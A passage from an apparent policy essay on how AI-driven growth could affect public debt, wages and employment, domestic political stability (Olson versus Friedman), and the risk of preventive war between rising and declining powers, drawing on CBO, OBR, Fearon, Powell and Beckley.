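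That may be too optimistic, because new borrowing costs more than 1.4 percent. According to CRFB (2026), CBO expects ten-year government bonds to yield 4.4 percent from 2031, with inflation of 2 percent. That is a real rate of 2.4 percent, and if the government paid it on all its debt, it would need growth of 5 percent. At the early December 2026 real yield of 2.9 percent, it would need 5.5 percent.

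### What could cancel the gain

In the example, raising growth from 2 to 4 percent slows the rise in debt by 1.9 points of GDP a year. A two-point rise in interest rates would cancel this gain, though only gradually, because old bonds keep paying their old rate until they mature. Investors who expect faster growth tend to demand higher yields, and CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). Lower debt would pull rates back down, though probably by less.

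Tax revenue could also be lower than expected, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), by Britain's official budget forecaster, the OBR, puts the average British tax rate at 46 percent on wages and salaries and 27 percent on profits. If 10 percent of GDP moved from wages to profits, revenue would fall by 1.9 percent of GDP, as much as doubling growth adds in the example. In the OBR's illustrative scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40 to 20 percent of GDP by 2075–76, and tax revenue ends up nearly 4 points of GDP lower. The OBR considers this scenario extreme, and the scenario assumes that future governments leave tax rates unchanged.

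A government could instead spend the gain. Faster growth raises wages in the private sector, and schools and hospitals have to match them to keep their staff. Retirees want their pensions to keep up with other people's incomes. Natasha Sarin, a co-founder of the Yale Budget Lab, says in the CFR podcast that AI may also require spending on displaced workers and on defence against foreign rivals.

### Estimates of AI's effect on public debt

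Dynan and colleagues, one of whom used to run the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), have made the most detailed American estimates. They start from CBO's projection that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056 and calculate how much lower it would be in four scenarios. The projection already includes a small allowance for AI, so the growth in these scenarios is additional.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, points of GDP |
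|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains in proportion to income | 0.5 | +16% | −39 |
| Only the top fifth gains | 0.5 | +16% | −49 |
| Only the top fifth gains, and 2% fewer people work | 0.5 | +16% | −49 |
| Only capital owners in the top fifth gain, and 6% fewer people work | 1.0 | +35% | −49 |

In the first scenario, debt still rises to 136 percent of GDP. If growth would otherwise have stayed at CBO's 1.8 percent, this scenario implies growth of about 2.3 percent a year, which is below Clark's range. The last scenario implies about 2.8 percent, close to his bear case.

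Most of the improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 and higher revenue for 2. The remaining 7 come from dividing the existing debt by a larger GDP, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates. Under current law, Social Security, the public pension system, links a new retiree's first payment to wages but raises later payments only with prices. Retirees' incomes therefore fall behind workers' incomes when productivity grows faster. Spending that Congress sets each year, including defence, would shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP.

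Dynan and colleagues doubt that governments would allow this. Defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and other spending set by Congress has shown none for six decades. If spending kept its share of GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

The OBR finds the same weakness in the British figures. If productivity grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster, debt would reach about 180 percent of GDP in 2075–76 instead of 300 percent. But if public spending also grew in line with GDP, the debt path would hardly change. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, with a plausible range from under 0.1 to 0.8.

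Oddly, debt falls further in the second American scenario, where only the richest fifth gains. Rich households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for everyone, so the same income yields more revenue. That advantage disappears when the gains go only to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15 percent of this income, because new equipment is lightly taxed, investors can postpone capital gains tax, and their heirs can avoid much of it. Even with twice the extra growth, debt would then fall by 49 points, compared with 94 points if the top fifth received the same gains partly as wages.

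Other estimates differ mainly in their time horizon and in what they leave out. CBO calculated in 2025 that an extra half-point of productivity growth would hold debt at 113 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). That calculation predates the 2025 tax cuts and assumes that Congress would spend none of the gain. CBO's newer baseline is already worse by about half the improvement that Dynan and colleagues expect.

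Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, examined a much larger boom over ten years. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. But AI might also let people live longer and draw pensions for more years, leave more people needing income support, shift income from wages to capital, raise interest rates, and start an arms race that increases defence spending. Together these effects could cancel more than half the gain, leaving a deficit of over 4 percent.

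Early gains look especially small. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), a Yale team estimated that growth of 3.3 percent a year with a falling labour share would bring in an extra $216 billion in 2030, when CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion. The gain would grow as the economy moved further above its old path, so the 2030 figure doesn't show the full effect, but bond investors may not be willing to wait decades for it.

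Debt forecasts also depend on assumptions about things other than growth. Khang, an economist quoted in The News' *What AI windfall?*, thinks AI will probably raise US growth to an average of 3 percent through 2040, and expects debt of around 120 percent of GDP by the late 2030s. CBO expects the same ratio in 2036 with growth of only 1.8 percent, so Khang must be much more pessimistic about the rest of the budget. If AI disappoints and borrowing costs rise, he expects debt of 180 percent of GDP.

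### Jobs and wealth if AI advances quickly

The experts in the 2026 survey expected rapid AI progress to change employment more than growth. In that scenario, Karger and colleagues report, they forecast that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. About half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs, would be due to AI, and most of the rest to ageing. They also forecast that the richest tenth of households would hold 80 percent of all wealth, up from roughly 70 percent today.

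Lower participation is not always bad. If wages rise and people choose to retire at 60 or work a four-day week, they are better off, and Dynan and colleagues think such a change would create little demand for new policies. But the same 55 percent figure could largely reflect people who lost their jobs and gave up looking.

People who lose their jobs to technology often do badly for a long time. Dynan and colleagues cite a study of American telephone operators, many of whom were in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade after mechanical switches replaced them. Sarin gives the older example of hand-loom weavers, whose real wages roughly halved within a few years of the power loom's arrival. In American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition after 2000, employment eventually recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered the labour market. Few of the workers who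 had lost their jobs found new ones. Other studies link job losses to drug overdoses and higher death rates.

That episode, which economists call the China shock, eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs. In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any one time. These people would be spread across the country, so fewer towns would collapse, but an unemployed paralegal would still need a new occupation. A study that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that the workers most exposed to AI are on average better able to change jobs than others. It also finds millions of exceptions, many in clerical work.

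None of these effects is clearly visible yet. Sarin's colleagues have found no difference in hiring between the occupations most and least exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.1 percent in July, compared with 4.1 percent overall, but a gap of that size is normal. Sarin also warns that the data are too coarse to show how the work within jobs is changing.

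Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Money alone may not satisfy people. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity.

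Retraining has a mixed record in the United States. Programmes work best when they prepare people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Another option is wage insurance, which the United States offered until 2022 to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. If a worker's new job paid less than the old one, the government covered half the difference for up to two years. Studies found that it got people back to work without lowering their later earnings. Extending it to workers displaced by AI would be harder, since it is hard to tell whether a particular person lost their job because of AI or something else.

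### Why the same growth can raise or lower wages

Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income, so its growth is roughly

$$\text{growth in pay} \approx \text{growth in output per hour} + \text{growth in labour's share}$$

If the US economy grows by 3 percent a year and hours worked grow by 0.3 percent, output per hour rises by 70 percent in twenty years. The next table shows the change in average pay if the labour share starts at 60 percent.

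| Labour's share after 20 years | Change in average hourly pay |
|---|---|
| 60% | +70% |
| 50% | +42% |
| 40% | +13% |
| 30% | −15% |

If GDP grew at CBO's rate of 1.8 percent a year and the labour share stayed stable, pay would rise by 35 percent. Workers would therefore be worse off with the faster growth if their share fell below about 47 percent. In OBR's scenario, British GDP nearly doubles between 2030–31 and 2075–76, but the wage share halves, so total pay ends up slightly lower than it started.

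Whether labour's share falls depends on what AI gets better at. In the earlier example, AI becomes ten times as productive at half of the economy's tasks and people do the other half, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Output rises to 1.8 times its old level. The price of AI's work falls so far that the human tasks, which now limit output, go from 50 to 91 percent of income, and the same number of people doing them earn 3.3 times as much.

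Output could also rise by the same amount partly because AI has taken over many human tasks. If the human share of income then fell from 50 to 25 percent, total pay would drop by 9 percent. Wages tend to rise when AI gets better at work it already does, but extending AI to new work puts downward pressure on them. Both happen at once, so the growth rate alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

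Several growth models lead to the second outcome once AI can do nearly everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation lowers wages by pushing workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by making that work more valuable. Wages can rise for ever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse when machines can do every task. In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, but that limit need not be below what people earn now. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

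History gives some reason to expect a milder result. Britain's wage share has been stable for forty years, even as computers and the internet spread. Following Acemoglu, the OBR explains that new technologies also create jobs, by making new kinds of work possible and by making people richer, so that they buy more. AI would break this pattern if it could do the new jobs too. The OBR estimates that over the next decade AI could replace the work of about 10 percent of the British workforce and assist a further 30 percent.

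### Olson's argument that rapid growth destabilises

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that fast growth weakened the ties that hold a society together. Most American officials at the time believed nearly the opposite. They thought that poverty bred communism and that growth made countries stable.

Rapid growth moves people out of villages, castes, guilds and extended families, often into cities, where agitators can reach them more easily. It also makes some people suddenly rich and others suddenly poor. The new poor resent what they have lost, and the new rich can be just as disruptive because they have money but lack the status and political power that the old elite still holds. Olson called this an almost Marxian "contradiction" between economic power and social prestige, in a passage quoted by The American Interest when it revisited the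 article in 2006.

Olson also argued that many people, perhaps most, could become poorer while the economy boomed. A country that invests more has to consume less for a time. Prices may rise faster than wages, and the gains may go to a few people. Suppose five families earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000. A year later they earn $19,000, $29,000, $39,000, $60,000 and $113,000. Average income has risen by 4 percent, but the three poorest families each earn $1,000 less, which is a 2.5 percent loss for the middle family and a larger one for the two below it.

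He was concerned with who gains and who loses, which is different from how unequal a society is. If growth enriched poor families and ruined rich ones, inequality could fall while the number of angry people rose. The distinction matters for AI because it might replace well-paid programmers and lawyers before it replaces cleaners.

Olson's examples included Russia under the last tsar and Cuba before Castro, which had both grown fast before their revolutions. But he chose examples that fitted his argument, and some were poor. For instance, he cited the growing Communist vote in Czechoslovakia during the 1950s, when the Communist government controlled the elections.

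He also thought his argument applied least to countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, because their institutions, unlike those of traditional societies, had developed amid constant change. Rich countries now also have unemployment benefits and public pensions, which soften the losses he had in mind. His argument about peasants moving to cities therefore cannot be applied to office workers and AI without adjustment.

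### The post-war boom, coups and tolerance

The quarter-century after 1945 is the hardest period for Olson to explain. Western Europe and Japan grew faster than Clark expects America to grow, and millions of people left farms for cities and factories. This was the kind of upheaval Olson described, yet democracy became stronger in West Germany, Italy and Japan. The American Interest attributes the calm in West Germany and Japan to clear rules, which the Allies had largely imposed after the war. The gains were also widely shared. Jobs were plentiful, pay rose along with output, and governments expanded pensions and health care, so most people who left farms moved to something better.

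No rich democracy had a revolution in this period, though politics was not entirely calm. Italy's Communists won about a quarter of the vote in 1963, after a decade of very fast growth, and strikes and student protests nearly brought down the French government in 1968. France's Fourth Republic did fall in 1958, but that crisis came from the war in Algeria rather than from economic change.

Statistical studies also mostly contradict Olson. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) examined 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were less likely where incomes were higher and growth was faster. But coups might themselves damage growth, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) dealt with this problem by studying changes in growth caused by rainfall, which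 rebels cannot influence. In 41 African countries, a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half.

The two results are better evidence that slumps are dangerous than that fast growth is safe, and neither settles the matter for rich countries. Olson had excluded palace coups from his argument because they often change little besides the ruler. A drought in a farming country is also very different from a boom that makes some people rich and puts others out of work.

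Evidence from rich democracies fits that reading. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers 20 developed countries from 1870 to 2014 and finds that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent on average after financial crises. Olson mentioned James Davies's theory that revolutions are most likely when a slump interrupts a long period of growth, because people have come to expect more. An AI boom that ended in a crash might therefore be more dangerous than steady growth, whether fast or slow.

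The strongest case for growth comes from the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge their lives by comparing them with how they used to live and how others live now. When incomes are rising, nearly everyone can live better than they used to, even though they can't all live better than their neighbours. People then worry less about their rank and become more willing to accept immigrants, extend rights to minorities and pay for the poor, whereas stagnant incomes make them more protective of what they have.

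Friedman's American examples include the spread of segregation laws during hard times in the late nineteenth century and the civil rights laws of the booming 1960s. The Great Depression is an exception, since it led to the New Deal rather than a turn against democracy. These examples are suggestive but not decisive, because politics has many other causes and a historian can usually find a boom or a slump near any event.

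### Speed or distribution

Olson and Friedman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Friedman's argument requires living standards to rise for most people, and GDP growth does not guarantee that. In the example of the five families, average income rises by 4 percent but three families are worse off than before, so Friedman's theory predicts resentment, as Olson's does.

The evidence suggests that political stability depends more on how growth is distributed than on how fast it is. Post-war Europe grew very fast, the gains were widely shared, and politics stayed mostly calm. The China shock hit the United States while its economy was growing at an ordinary pace, and it still did lasting damage in the places that lost out. Growth of 4 percent a year would probably calm politics if it raised most people's pay, but growth of 2 percent would not if it cut their pay.

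The speed of change matters mainly because it affects how many people have to change occupation mid-career. If careers last forty years, about 2.5 percent of the people in an occupation retire each year. Employers can then halve its size in about 27 years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who retire. If AI halves it in five years, retirement covers only about a fifth of the cuts, and the remaining cuts require dismissals. This could happen even if GDP growth stayed at 2 percent, so the growth rate is a poor guide to the disruption.

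Governments can spread the gains through taxes and benefits, but they would struggle to reduce their debts at the same time. Sarin suggests raising the tax rate on the largest and most profitable 2 percent of companies from 21 to at most 28 percent. A tax on profits would reach the winners from AI without governments having to predict who they will be, although it would need an international agreement to stop profits moving abroad. She expects support for displaced workers to use up some of the revenue that could otherwise reduce the deficit. Most of the debt reduction that Dynan and colleagues find depends on pensions and public services falling behind other incomes. If a government let this happen, it would owe less, but more voters would feel that they had missed out on the boom.

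## Why uneven growth between states can lead to war

When one state grows much faster than another, war becomes more likely because the slower one may prefer fighting soon to bargaining later from a weaker position. If every country grew by 3 to 5 percent a year, the balance of power between them would stay roughly as it is. States usually have time to adjust to a growth gap of two or three percentage points a year, but a gap of 15 or 20 points would leave them far less. AI might also change military strength directly, well before it had much effect on GDP.

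### How output becomes military power

A larger economy can pay for larger armed forces at the same sacrifice. Take two countries with equal economies that each spend 3 percent of GDP on defence. If one grows at a rate of $g_1$ and the other at $g_2$, the ratio between their economies after $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)^{t}$$

If two countries' economies start at the same size and one grows 5 percent a year while the other grows 2 percent, the first will be 1.34 times as large as the second after ten years. If both grew 5 percent a year, both countries would be much richer, but their economies would still be the same size.

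Ships and aircraft last for decades, so armed forces change more slowly than budgets. The next table assumes that both countries grew by 2 percent a year in the past and keep spending 3 percent of GDP on defense, and that equipment lasts twenty years. The last column shows what the slower-growing country would have to spend to match its rival's budget in that year.

| Growth rates | Years | Ratio of economies | Ratio of equipment | Share of GDP needed to match |
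|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 10 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 3.3% |
| 5% and 2% | 10 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 4.0% |
| 5% and 2% | 20 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 5.4% |
| 20% and 2% | 5 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 6.8% |
| 20% and 2% | 10 | 5.08 | 1.98 | 15.2% |

If one country grows at 5 percent a year and its rival at 2 percent, the faster country's economy is a third larger after ten years, but it has only a tenth more military equipment. The rival can match its military budget by spending an additional 1 percent of GDP, as many countries have done when they felt threatened. If the faster country grew at 20 percent a year instead, the rival would have to spend 15 percent of GDP in total, which few states have sustained in peacetime.

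The table leaves out the quality of the weapons. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer was invented for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. If the fastest-growing country also has the best technology, its military advantage will be larger than the table suggests.

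### Overtaking, expansion and war

The best-known theory linking growth to war is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958 and later tested with Jacek Kugler. They argued that peace is most secure when one state is clearly the strongest and is satisfied with the existing order, and that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes that order catches up with the leader and overtakes it. In *The War Ledger* (1980), they compared pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975. War broke out in five of the ten periods in which one power was overtaking the other and in none of the other ten, which is a striking pattern but a very small sample.

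In his 1988 essay *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin traced a similar idea back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides. He called the uneven growth of power "the driving force of international relations". Gilpin argued that an international system is stable as long as changes do not threaten the vital interests of the dominant states. It becomes unstable when economic and technological change weakens the leading state's position.

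Organski, Kugler and Gilpin emphasize relative growth. In *Nations in conflict*, Choucri and North (1975) gave growth itself a larger role. They built a statistical model of the great powers from 1870 to 1914 in which growing countries expand abroad until their interests collide. The rivals then spend more on arms and form opposing alliances, and violence becomes more likely. *The Theory of Lateral Pressure*, a later summary of this research, describes conflict as beginning when two spheres of influence meet.

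If Choucri and North are right, great powers could grow equally fast and still come into conflict. An AI boom needs chips, minerals and electricity, and countries might compete for them. But countries can buy what they need, and growth in services may require much less territory than growth did in 1900.

### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

These theories don't explain why states fight instead of settling. War is expensive, so there should be a settlement that reflects each side's strength and leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed how a shift in power can prevent such a deal even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is. The rising state would like to promise that it will not exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise, which is known as the commitment problem.

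The argument fits into a short calculation. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as control of a trade route. The declining state would win a war with probability $p$ this year but only $p - D$ from next year on. The winner keeps the whole stake for good. A payment next year is worth only $d$ times as much as the same payment now, with $d$ below one, and war costs the declining state $c$ once. If it fights now, it can expect

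$$\frac{p}{1-d} - c$$

because an income of 1 a year for ever is worth $1/(1-d)$ today.

If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole stake this year. Next year the rising state will offer just enough to avoid a war, which is what the declining state could then expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most

$$1 + d\left(\frac{p-D}{1-d} - c\right)$$

The declining state attacks if the first expression is larger than the second, and the inequality simplifies to

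$$\frac{dD}{1-d} > (1-p) + (1-d)\,c$$

The left side is the present value of all the bargaining strength the state will lose. The right side is the most the state can gain by waiting a year. Waiting would give it the part of this year's stake that it could not expect to win by fighting, and would delay the cost of war. When the loss exceeds the gain, no concession can satisfy the state. Fearon's condition is the same except for the symbols.

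For example, let $p$ be 0.7, $d$ be 0.9 and $c$ be 2. The stake is worth 10 in total, so war costs a fifth of that. If the state's chance of winning drops to 0.5 within a year, war now is worth 5 to it and peace is worth at most 3.7. To keep the peace, the rising state would have to hand over 2.3 times that year's stake within the year. It could promise to hand over the rest later, but it would have no reason to do so once it was stronger.

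If the same drop takes ten years, at two percentage points a year, the rising state can keep the peace by conceding 68 percent of the stake in the first year, 66 percent in the second and so on down to 50 percent in the tenth. After that, 30 percent is enough. The rising state is able to make each concession in the year it is due, so neither side has to trust a promise about the distant future. With these numbers, war becomes unavoidable if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than about 5.6 points in the first year. The two states could therefore avoid war if a 20-point drop were spread evenly over four years, but not over three.

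As Fearon puts it, the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. The rising state could avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon suggests that European states did this when one of them gained territory and let its rivals make gains too.

### How large a shift it takes

The model makes war look too easy. For states that care a great deal about the future, a one-time cost hardly matters next to a stake that lasts for ever. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction $f$ of the stake, and lets the declining state make the offers. If both states are patient enough, the declining state attacks when

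$$D > \frac{f}{1-f}$$

If war destroys 10 percent of the stake, a shift of 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 percent, the shift must be 25 points. If it destroys half, no shift can be large enough.

In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell doubts that shifts in power between real states are often that large. A state that falls behind economically can spend a larger share of its output on arms, as in the table above, so a large change in resources need not lead to a large change in power.

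However, rearming can also lead to war. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Spending 4 percent of GDP on defence instead of 3 is unlikely to drive a government to war, but having to spend 15 percent indefinitely might.

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) models shifts in power that continue over many periods and finds that slow ones can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

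### Europe before 1914

The standard example of a dangerous power transition is Germany overtaking Britain before the First World War. According to Maddison's estimates, the German economy grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1913 and the British economy by 1.9 percent, which raised Germany's output from about 72 percent of Britain's to 106 percent. Germany used its new wealth to build a battle fleet that threatened Britain, and the two countries were at war by August 1914.

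A growth gap of less than one percentage point was therefore enough for Germany to overtake Britain before the First World War. But this took more than forty years, which gave Britain time to respond. It built more battleships than Germany and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Britain joined the war after Germany attacked France and Belgium, and did not start it to stop Germany's rise.

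The commitment problem fits Germany's fear of Russia better. Fearon writes that German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they saw Russian military power growing. A stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans more aggressively without attacking Germany, and that would have endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but Austria-Hungary could not have enforced the promise once Russia had become stronger.

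Total output would have been a poor guide to this danger, because in Maddison's figures the Russian economy grew slightly more slowly than the German one between 1870 and 1913. German generals were alarmed by a plan to enlarge the Russian army greatly by 1917 and by new railways that would carry it to the border much faster. They expected the shift in military power to take about three years, and it had more to do with how Russia used its resources than with how fast those resources grew.

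It is less clear that this fear caused the war. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame. Fearon thinks German leaders probably hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

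### Peaceful overtaking

The United States gained on Britain much faster than Germany did. Maddison puts American growth from 1870 to 1913 at 3.9 percent a year, two points above Britain's. The two economies were about the same size in 1870, and by 1913 the American one was 2.3 times as large. Britain gave way on one issue after another, including control of a future canal through Central America, and later relied on American help in both world wars.

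Distance made this easier. The United States could not threaten Britain itself, while a British war against it would have put Canada at risk and had little chance of success. In the model's terms, the stake was small and war was costly. Both countries also had elected governments. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* argues that authoritarian leaders of declining states have preferred to attack rising rivals, while no democracy has ever started such a war. Democracies have accommodated the rival, formed alliances or built up their own forces, depending on what kind of government the rival has.

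That rule has at least one likely exception. *Putin's Preventive War* counts Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as a preventive war, and Israel was a democracy. But Israel was not a leading power in decline, so the rule may still hold for great powers.

The closest modern case is China, whose economy grew by roughly 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2010, while America's grew by about 3 percent. China's output therefore grew about sevenfold relative to America's, but the two countries did not go to war. According to Beckley's *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (2025), China's GDP in dollars rose from 12 to 41 percent of America's between 2000 and 2010 alone.

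China started so far behind that even this growth left it much weaker than the United States, so the American chance of winning a war changed far less than the ratio of the two economies. Duan adds in *Power transition in process* that a dominant state may find it hard to recognise a challenger early, particularly if the challenger avoids provoking it. By the time China was clearly a rival, a war would have been extremely damaging. A growth gap of seven points can therefore last for thirty years without war, but a similar gap between two states of nearly equal power would be more dangerous.

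### What the statistical studies find

It is easy to choose historical cases selectively. Beckley cites Graham Allison's count of ten cases in the past 250 years in which a rising power confronted a ruling one, seven of which ended in war, but accepts that the choice of cases is debatable. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reach almost the opposite conclusion: power transitions are very rare, have usually been peaceful, and seldom result from different rates of economic growth, but more often from war.

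Few states ever overtake a leading power, so it is easier to test whether smaller shifts in power matter. A good test also needs to measure what leaders expected, since a state attacks to prevent a future decline. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to predict each state's future power and its chance of winning a war against each other state. When a state's predicted chance of winning a future war against another state rises, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports Fearon's argument, although the model's predictions may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

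The point at which a rising state overtakes its rival may not be especially dangerous. Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), argue that a predictable shift should have the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength. *Unfair fights* finds that attacks to prevent a rival's rise are more likely when the two sides start out very unequal. One reason, which follows from the condition derived above, is that a state almost certain to win now gains less by waiting, so a smaller shift is enough to make it attack.

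Kim and Morrow also explain why shifts in power might come before world wars that nobody chose. Nobody starts a war expecting it to be long and bloody, but a shift may set off a small war that spreads because other powers have allies or interests at stake. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. They find that measures of a state's strength have to include the support it can expect from allies, which comparing two states' GDP leaves out.

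Military plans seem to matter as well. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) compares twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and argues that war is likely if the declining state plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely if it expects a long war of attrition. A plausible reason is that leaders who expect a quick victory also expect light losses. Germany had a plan for rapid victory in 1914.

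Experiments allow cleaner comparisons, though the stakes are much lower than in real decisions about war. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising side made the offers and its chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. The declining side fought less often when the increase was smaller or when the rising side could bind itself to a future offer. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. The participants behaved much as Fearon's model predicts.

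The strongest doubt concerns why states fight. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow collects data on wars since 1648 and finds that rising, great and dominant powers have fought for standing far more often than for security or material interest. He concludes that the data support neither power transition theory nor rationalist theories such as Fearon's. But these motives are hard to separate, because a state that loses power usually loses standing too. The evidence that an expected shift in power somewhat raises the risk of war is much stronger than the evidence that one state overtaking another usually leads to war.

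### Nuclear weapons and trade

Nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive war. They make war between great powers so destructive that hardly any shift in power could justify it. They also make relative growth less important, since a country whose economy is half the size of its rival's can still destroy the rival's cities.

Nuclear weapons have not ended preventive wars altogether. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and China's 1950 intervention in Korea both fit the logic of preventive war. In 1950, the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none. Neither war became nuclear, and a growth gap could still contribute to conflicts of that kind, for example over Taiwan.

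AI could also make nuclear deterrence less reliable. Nuclear submarines can retaliate after an attack because an enemy cannot find them. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. Sensors that nobody expects before the next century could then appear by 2040, when submarines ordered today would still be entering service. If a country could locate its rival's submarines, the balance of power would change suddenly, even with both economies growing at the same rate.

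Trade also raises the cost of war. Beckley cites an estimate that China would lose 14 to 21 percent of its GDP if trade with the United States and its allies stopped, and the United States 4 to 7 percent. But trade did not prevent war in 1914, when Britain and Germany were major trading partners. Trade can also speed up the shift in power by helping the rising state grow.

### Which economy is larger

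GDP is also a poor measure of power. Whether China's economy has overtaken America's depends on how GDP is measured. At market exchange rates, it was 64 percent as large in 2024, but after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, it became the larger of the two around the middle of the 2010s. The adjusted figure is more useful for estimating how many soldiers and locally made ships China can pay for, since these cost less there, while the exchange-rate figure is better for imported chips or oil.

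Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks both figures exaggerate China's strength. He prefers to measure net resources, meaning what a state has left after supporting its people, running its economy and protecting its territory. A poor country with a huge population can have a large GDP but little to spare for a war. Nineteenth-century China had one of the largest economies in Eurasia but lost repeatedly to smaller countries. Beckley finds that over the past two centuries, the side with greater net resources won 80 percent of wars and every rivalry between great powers.

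### Beckley's argument and what AI would change

Beckley argues that the age of rising powers is ending, because no country now grows fast enough to overturn the balance of power. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949, and only China has become one since. Rapid rises depended on new technology, growing populations and successful conquest. Productivity growth has slowed, most industrial countries will have fewer workers, and conquest has become harder and less profitable. He expects China to lose about 240 million working-age people over the next 25 years, almost a quarter of its total, while the United States gains about 8 million.

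Beckley's evidence that China has already peaked is less convincing. Measured in dollars, China's GDP fell from 70 to 64 percent of America's between 2020 and 2024, but this was because the yuan weakened and American prices rose much faster than Chinese ones. Chinese output still grew faster than American output, according to official figures. His case for a long slowdown depends more on China's shrinking workforce and heavy debt, which are harder to dismiss.

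He also expects AI to change little, citing a common estimate that it will add about one percentage point to annual growth and arguing that the worst labour shortages are in physical and social work. But if a country loses a quarter of its workers over 25 years, its workforce shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year, and one extra point of productivity growth would offset most of the effect on output.

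This would not change the balance of power if the United States gained a point too. The balance depends on differences in growth between countries, and ordinary estimates of AI's effect imply small ones. In the OECD's fast scenario, AI adds about half a point more to annual growth in the United States than in Italy or Japan, which would make the American economy 5 percent larger relative to theirs after ten years. China's GDP is 64 percent of America's, and to catch up in ten years it would have to grow nearly five points a year faster. If growth is in Clark's range, Beckley's conclusion mostly holds.

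Beckley's argument would no longer hold if AI and robots could do most work in only one large country, because a shrinking workforce would then hardly matter there. His own figures suggest that either China or the United States could lead. China has the largest electricity grid and a vast number of industrial robots, while the United States had about five times as much AI computing power when he wrote. If one of them grew by 20 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, the gap would open faster than any between great powers in the past two centuries.

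Leaders might also attack before any such gap appeared. In Fearon's model, war depends on the shift in power that the declining state expects, so a government that believed forecasts of 30 percent growth in a rival state might consider attacking even if the rival would actually grow by only 3 percent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to the period before one state develops AI far more capable than people. Uncertainty about the forecasts could also hold a government back, since few leaders would start a war to prevent a boom that might never happen.

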